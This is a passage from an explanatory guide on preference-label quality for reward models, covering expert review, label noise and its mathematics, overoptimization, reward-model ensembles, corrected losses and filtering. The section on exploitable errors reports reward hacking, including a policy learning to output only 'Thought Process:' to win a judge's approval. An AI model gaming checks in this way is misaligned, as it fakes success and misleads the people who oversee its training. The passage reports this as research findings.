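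Projects can also repeat items to test experts' consistency, as they do with novices. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported such a check. An expert who reverses many of their own decisions can't serve as a fixed standard for others. If two experts are each consistent but keep disagreeing, they are probably applying different standards, and more votes won't settle which standard the project should use.

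### Humanity's Last Exam

Expert review can fail even when the experts are well qualified, if their instructions leave out the most important check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents a collection of very difficult questions for testing AI models. Its answers passed through human experts in much the same way as preference data does. Reviewers saw a question only after leading AI models had failed to give the official answer.

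The reviewers mainly judged whether each question followed the guidelines, for instance on difficulty and precision. They did not have to verify the whole solution if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is often too short to check the answer to a question at the edge of current research.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity’s Last Exam. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, an AI agent searched the scientific literature and independent specialists helped check the answers. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted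 share at 29% and also points to the few minutes reviewers had for each question.

The organisers replied with lower figures. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. On a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, their own review found about 18%, or 25% when they relied on a single reviewer instead of several. Several reviewers together therefore rejected at least 7 of every 25 objections that a single reviewer raised. A project that let one expert overrule answers would have changed many that other experts were willing to defend.

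The rule for selecting questions also made the reviewers' job harder. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and AI models correctly solve 90% of the others. The models "fail" all the questions with a wrong answer, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake as the author, but only 10% of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 submissions, 50 faulty questions and 95 sound ones then reach the reviewers, which raises the share with wrong answers from 5% to 34%. The same thing happens in tiered projects that send experts the labels that differ from a model's. Reviewers of such a queue need more time per item than reviewers of a random sample.

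Later checks suggest that the problem extends beyond chemistry and biology to physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how AI models reason about physics, closely examined 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and solution separately, AI models attempted the question eight times, and internal experts weighed the evidence. Only 668 items passed unchanged. When a faulty item seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and internal experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because the specialists disagreed or lacked the necessary expertise.

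Many of the 1,143 revisions concern the wording or the explanation, not the answer. When the answer itself was at fault, it was usually plainly incorrect rather than just incomplete or vague.

The AI models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items with a revised question or answer. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba take this as support for their corrections, but the support is weaker than it looks because the experts who made the final decisions could see AI models' answers. If those answers anchored the experts, the models' scores would rise even where the original answer was right. The large group of uncertain items is more reassuring, as it suggests that the reviewers did not feel obliged to decide every item.

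### Returning corrections to raters and guidelines

A correction improves one label. To improve the next batch, the project has to find out why the novice chose differently. Harvey and colleagues, who also reviewed 132 publications on labelling quality, distinguish five causes that call for different responses. The examples here apply their scheme to preference pairs:

| Cause | Example | Response |
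|---|---|---|
| The rater did not follow the instructions | A rater approves a citation without opening the link | Explain the mistake, retrain the rater or, if it continues, remove them |
| The instructions are ambiguous | They don't say whether a missing warning outweighs a clear explanation | Rewrite the instructions |
| The item lacks necessary information | The right dose depends on the patient's age, which the prompt omits | Add the information or drop the pair |
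| The judgement depends on personal values | Raters differ on whether a joke suits a sad message | State whose standard applies |
| The wrong kind of rater did the work | Someone submits an AI model's choice as a human preference | Exclude those labels |

Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who blamed the rater for every low-agreement label and refused to pay for it. This is unfair to the raters, and it leaves any ambiguous instructions in place for the next group.

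The reviewer should record a cause and a one-sentence reason with each overturned label. A reason such as "A recommends potassium to someone taking lisinopril" gives a novice something to look for next time, which "B is better" does not. If the same reason recurs across many raters, the project team should change the instructions, add an example and create new gold items that test the point. It also has to find earlier labels affected by the old wording. Otherwise, the dataset will contain two conflicting standards, and a reward model will learn a mixture of them.

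Raters who learn from feedback what a particular reviewer likes can agree with that reviewer more often without becoming more accurate. The team should measure improvement on new items, using blind labels from an expert who did not write the feedback. This takes more checking than most projects plan for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 15% to 10%, the team would need about 680 checked labels from before the feedback and another 680 from after it.

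### Comparing tiered and all-expert labels

Whether a project should use tiers depends on how well the model trained on the labels performs, so counting wrong labels does not settle the question. None of the documented preference pipelines, from BeaverTails to *LegalRewardBench*, trained one model on tiered labels and another on expert labels for the same pairs.

Such an experiment would be straightforward but expensive. Researchers would have novices label a set of pairs and experts review those labels, have other experts label the same pairs from scratch, and train otherwise identical reward models on the two sets of labels. A third group of experts, who had seen neither set, would label the test pairs. With 1,000 test pairs and a reward model that is right 80% of the time, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so detecting a small difference would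 take several thousand pairs.

The researchers should also compare the two methods at equal cost. At the earlier prices, and assuming independent errors, $250,000 buys 10,000 pairs labelled by one expert or about 14,700 pairs labelled in tiers. The tiered set might train a better model because it is larger, even if experts working alone produced more accurate labels.

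## How remaining errors affect the reward model and the trained model

The number of wrong labels in a dataset doesn't reliably predict how much harm they do. A reward model trained on thousands of scattered mistakes can still rank most answers correctly, but a few hundred mistakes of the same kind can make it prefer dangerous answers.

### Random flips and reversed preferences

Suppose raters who know the facts would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and random errors then flip each label with probability ε. A label for A comes either from a vote for A that stays as it is or from a vote for B that flips, so the share of labels for A is

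p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). While ε is below 50%, p and p′ are on the same side of ½, so the better answer still receives most of the labels and only the reward gap shrinks. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, p′ is 0.74, and the best-fitting reward gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

Large reward gaps shrink the most. If 99% of informed raters would choose A, perhaps because B is dangerous, the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35, so the reward model penalises a dangerous answer only slightly more than a clumsy one.

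Random errors also increase the number of labels a project needs for an equally reliable ranking. That number grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. Compared with error-free labels, the project needs 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

The same formula applies to systematic errors. Suppose the worse answer looks more polished on one kind of pair, and this flips 70% of the labels there. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.7, p′ is 0.34 and the gap is −0.66, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher. Collecting more labels makes this outcome more certain. With 11 labels, the majority still has a 13% chance of favouring the better answer by luck, but with 101 labels the chance is below 0.1%.

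The earlier batch of 10,000 pairs shows what this means for expert review. Novices got only 30% of its 1,000 hard pairs right. If every pair has one clearly better answer and the reward model pools the evidence from the hard pairs, it learns these gaps:

| Plan | Wrong labels among hard pairs | Reward gap in favour of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three novices, majority vote | 78% | −1.29 |
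| Expert decides split votes | 37% | 0.51 |
| Expert also labels all medical questions | 5% | 2.94 |

On the hard pairs, the expert reverses a wrong preference. A majority vote on the other 9,000 pairs already produces a gap of about 2.8 in the right direction, and the expert only widens it.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Two often-cited experiments on label noise are now of historical interest, since their models were tiny by current standards. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's preferences as correct. They used it to label pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of chatbot replies, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on them with DPO. They then used the reward model to measure how often the trained model's outputs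 beat those from before DPO.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise, but with completely random labels it made the model worse.

The researchers tried three kinds of error: label flips spread evenly over all pairs, flips that were more common on close pairs, and flips caused by random noise in the two answers' scores. All three did about the same harm, but none favoured a particular style, so the experiment doesn't cover errors that novices share.

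*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test on reward models. The researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones, about half of which would be right by luck. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. As the share of random labels rose from a quarter to three quarters, accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on ordinary chat and from 68% to 55%, close to chance, on harder chat comparisons.

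Theory helps explain why some preferences withstand noise much better than others. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training on examples that form two groups in a model's internal representation, with opposite correct labels. They prove that if the groups are compact and far apart, then with enough data the error on new examples stays close to zero until the flip rate ε approaches 50%. If the groups overlap, accuracy starts to fall at a much lower flip rate, and the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors.

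Im and Li also fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on statements that did or did not express a certain attitude, flipping up to half of the labels. Accuracy stayed high with more flipped labels when the model represented an attitude's positive and negative examples very differently. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions tolerated more noise than the same model without that training, and a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated the least. The same residual error rate may therefore be harmless for one model and harmful for another.

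Im and Li's proof assumes that every label has the same chance of flipping. They suggest it would also apply when the chance varies between examples, if the average rate is used. Using the average seems safe only if the errors aren't concentrated in one recognisable kind of pair. With a majority vote in the 10,000-pair batch, the average error rate is only 13%, but the reward model still learns the wrong preference on the hard pairs.

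### How training finds overrated answers

Im and Li studied methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the policy also generates new answers, and training can favour those that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it overoptimization when the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example. The policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Suppose the quality of the policy's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores 99% of them perfectly. The other 1% are polished but wrong, with a true quality of −2, but the reward model ranks them above all the others.

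| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking an overrated answer | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 |
| 1,024 | Over 99.9% | −2.00 |

Selecting answers by their reward model score improves them at first, but when the selection is heavy, almost all the chosen answers are ones the reward model overrated. Testing the reward model on a random sample of answers would give little warning of this, because it is nearly always right on such a sample.

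Reinforcement learning has the same effect without generating hundreds of answers each time. The ideal policy gives an answer a probability proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), so if two answers start out equally likely, it chooses the better one with probability σ(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With β at 0.1, the policy almost always chooses the better answer when the gap is 2.20, and still does when 20% random flips reduce the gap to 1.05. With the reversed gap of −0.66, it chooses the better answer only about 0.1% of the time, even though a third of the labels on those pairs were right.

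The other historical experiment, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford, 2023), links overoptimization to label noise. It simulated crowd workers using 13 AI annotators with different prompts and underlying models, and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency.

The researchers trained reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels flipped and used each for best-of-n sampling. At 25% and 35%, they saw overoptimization, with quality rising at first and then falling as n increased. Labels from real crowd workers also led to overoptimization. They found no such decline at 0% or 17.5%, or when they used 13 different annotators without flipping any labels.

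Randomly flipped labels shouldn't change which answers win if data is unlimited. But AlpacaFarm used only 10,000 prompts for its preference labels, so some kinds of answer will receive too many wrong labels by chance, and a search through many answers is likely to find those answers.

The simulated noise also seems to have hurt the trained models. People preferred answers from a model trained on the noisy labels to those of an older OpenAI model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. Before either kind of training, the figure was 44%. The two sets of labels also differed in other ways, so the noise may not explain the whole difference.

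AlpacaFarm also shows how training can magnify a mild preference for longer answers. Crowd workers chose the longer answer 62% of the time. When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, average length rose from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the extra text was presumably useful, but Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts in the trained models' answers and could not tell whether accuracy had improved.

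#### Combining several reward models

Developers can use several reward models to make overrated answers harder for the trained model to find. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data, with and without 25% of the labels flipped. It tested three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty when the models disagreed.

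With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, all three ways of combining scores from several reward models raised the final score by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. The two more cautious methods also stopped overoptimization, but averaging did not, since one very high score can outweigh the others.

For reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a larger one (β = 0.2), which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it improved much less.

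These ensembles work because their members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues varied only the starting values and the order of the data, so a preference that most raters share would probably appear in all five models and inflate all five scores. Taking the lowest score would then not remove the error.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

The most recent evidence on this distinction comes from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, such as programs that test code or compare a maths answer with a key. Reward models trained on human preferences were mostly outside its scope, so the results apply to preference data only by analogy.

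One measure of a checker is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers it rejects. If both rates are ε, J is 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which randomly flipping a share ε of preference labels shrinks the average preference. If the checker's errors are random, theory predicts that the trained model learns more slowly when J is positive, doesn't learn when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

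Models vary widely in how well they tolerate random reward errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, only 4 points below the result with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

An error is exploitable if it rewards something the policy can learn to produce. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. In another case, an AI judge approved responses that began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became only the words "Thought Process:".

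Other systematic errors are not exploitable. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the policy can learn that wrong answer, but not a trick that works on other questions. When researchers replaced 10% of correct answers with a model's own mistakes, accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points, and it fell by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

A policy can exploit raters' preference for long or confident-sounding answers on almost any prompt. A rater's misunderstanding about one rare drug does less damage because few prompts involve that drug, although it could still endanger the people who ask about it. An expert with limited time should therefore look first for rating mistakes caused by an answer's style.

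The effect of a reward error also depends on how often the policy already produces the rewarded feature. In the arithmetic experiment, the damage varied with how common the trigger was before training and how much reward it added. Long, polished answers are already common, so training can reinforce them from the start.

Checkers can also become less accurate as the policy improves. In one study, an AI checker without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. In a tiered project, experts could do this by reading some of the highest-reward answers, which are the most likely to be overrated.

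### Correcting the loss

Training methods can try to compensate for errors that remain in the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO for labels that flip at a known rate ε:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(label as given) − ε · L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L is the ordinary DPO loss. At 20% noise, the loss for each label as recorded gets a weight of 1.33, and the loss with the label reversed gets a weight of −0.33. Over many labels, this gives the same average loss as correct labels would. At 45% noise, the weights become 5.5 and −4.5, so a few labels can strongly affect training in either direction. At 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

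A random audit can estimate ε, but the formula assumes that the same rate applies to every pair. If it doesn't, the correction can make systematic errors worse. In the 10,000-pair batch with a majority vote, 12.9% of labels are wrong overall, but only 21.6% are right on the hard pairs. Reversing the flip formula with the overall rate gives

(0.216 − 0.129) / (1 − 2 × 0.129) = 0.117

On hard pairs, the corrected loss treats more than half of the few correct labels as accidents, and the reward gap moves from −1.29 to −2.02. On the other 9,000 pairs, 94.4% of labels are right, so the same calculation gives an impossible preference of 110%. Training toward that target would widen the reward gap without limit.

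*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the chance of a flip depends on the pair's content and how the two answers relate, which suits preference data better. With the correct rate for the hard pairs, 78.4%, the formula fully recovers the right preference.

As with the Dawid-Skene method, though, the novices' votes alone can't reveal that rate, so the project needs expert labels on a sample of similar pairs.

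Gupta and Joshi report a related failure with automatic checkers. A corrected training method did not help when the wrong answers followed the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

### Soft labels

Instead of using one error rate, developers can give each label its own degree of confidence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, take the average reward gap μ from ten reward models and replace the original label with the probability σ(μ). The new loss is

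−σ(μ) · ln P(chosen answer better) − [1 − σ(μ)] · ln P(rejected answer better)

The rater's choice of "That's a tough one" over useful study advice had a μ of −5.86, so the soft label gives that choice a probability of 0.3%, which practically reverses it. In another pair, both replies to a request for a running routine asked almost the same question. Their gap was 0.003, so the soft label is almost exactly 50% and the pair has little effect on the ranking.

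The team also trained reward models on separate parts of the data. Models trained only on the 20% of labels with the lowest values of μ did worse than chance on other pairs. Reversing those labels made them useful, so most were probably wrong. Models trained on the next 20% learned almost nothing.

Soft labels and a related adjustment also improved the final policy. GPT-4 compared the new policy's answers with those of a policy whose reward model had used the original labels. The new policy won 69% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost 7%. On helpfulness, it won 24% and lost 16%. The rest were ties. The developers used no KL penalty for either policy, so flaws in the reward model probably did more harm than usual.

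Wang and colleagues note that reversing or softening labels works only if a project can accurately identify the noisy ones. If GPT-4 correctly judged the 500 validation labels that the reward models rated least likely to be correct, reversing them all would correct 418 and make the other 82 wrong.

### Filtering

A project can also remove doubtful pairs instead of reversing their labels, but a filter can remove only the errors it can detect. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose two answers had similar scores. This helped when most errors were on close pairs, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common on pairs with a clearly better answer as on close ones. The filter also used scores from the reward model that defined the correct answers, which no real project has.

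#### Optimal transport

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, build a filter into the training process. Their method, SelectiveRM, scores answers individually rather than in pairs and repeats these steps:

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every answer.
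3. Software calculates the cost of matching each labelled example to each prediction. The cost is low if the texts are similar and the label is close to the predicted score.
4. It finds the cheapest set of matches, with a chosen share κ of the data taking part.
5. The reward model learns from the matched examples, while the unmatched ones have no influence in that round.

Optimal transport takes its name from the mathematical problem of moving goods at the lowest total cost. The ordinary version has to move everything, which would force the reward model to fit the wrong labels too, but SelectiveRM can leave some of them out. Pan and colleagues found that κ worked best at about one minus the noise rate, so a project has to estimate what share of its labels are wrong before it starts.

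SelectiveRM was tested on three datasets with flipped labels and unchanged test data. It reduced the mean squared error of the predicted scores from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. Policies trained with its reward models also became modestly safer. On a test of resistance to harmful requests, a Qwen model's safety score was 0.745 with SelectiveRM, compared with 0.727 with ordinary training and 0.740 with the best competing method.

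Pan and colleagues also estimated the noise in existing datasets with Cleanlab, a separate program that flags labels which look inconsistent with the rest of the data:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | People | 47.8% |

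The 39% for Anthropic's data is well above the quarter of labels that Wang and colleagues flagged as doubtful using reward models. The two methods measure different things, and neither shows how many labels are wrong. Cleanlab's count covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of training pairs, so Cleanlab seems to have assessed each answer separately. A decent answer that lost to a better one could easily look mislabelled. If a project took the figure literally and set κ to 0.61, it would leave out about 125,000 samples, many of which may be correctly labelled.

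#### When a filter removes the expert's labels

SelectiveRM depends on correct labels being more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels are. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when errors follow a regular pattern. Mistakes that most novices share follow such a pattern. If an expert corrects only some of them, the corrected labels disagree with the uncorrected ones, which is the kind of inconsistency a filter removes.

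Suppose a project has 100 similar medical pairs, and a majority vote labels 78% of them incorrectly. An expert then correctly relabels 20 chosen at random. Of the other 80 labels, about 63 are still wrong and 17 are right. A filter that removes the minority view deletes all 37 correct labels, including the expert's 20. The reward model would have learned a moderate preference for the worse answers from the unfiltered data, but after filtering it has no evidence against those answers.

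With the same starting error rate, the expert would have to relabel more than 36% of such pairs before most labels were correct and the filter began to help. A few expert corrections spread across many topics will rarely reach that level on any of them. The project could instead have the expert work on one topic until most of its labels are correct, and leave uncorrected pairs on other suspect topics out of training.

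Expert labels also need protection from automatic cleaning. The project team can record which tier produced each label, exempt expert labels from deletion, and send any that the cleaning filter flags to a second expert. If the filter flags expert labels more often than novice labels on the same topic, it has probably learned the novices' mistake, and the team should stop using it on that topic until experts have labelled more of the pairs.
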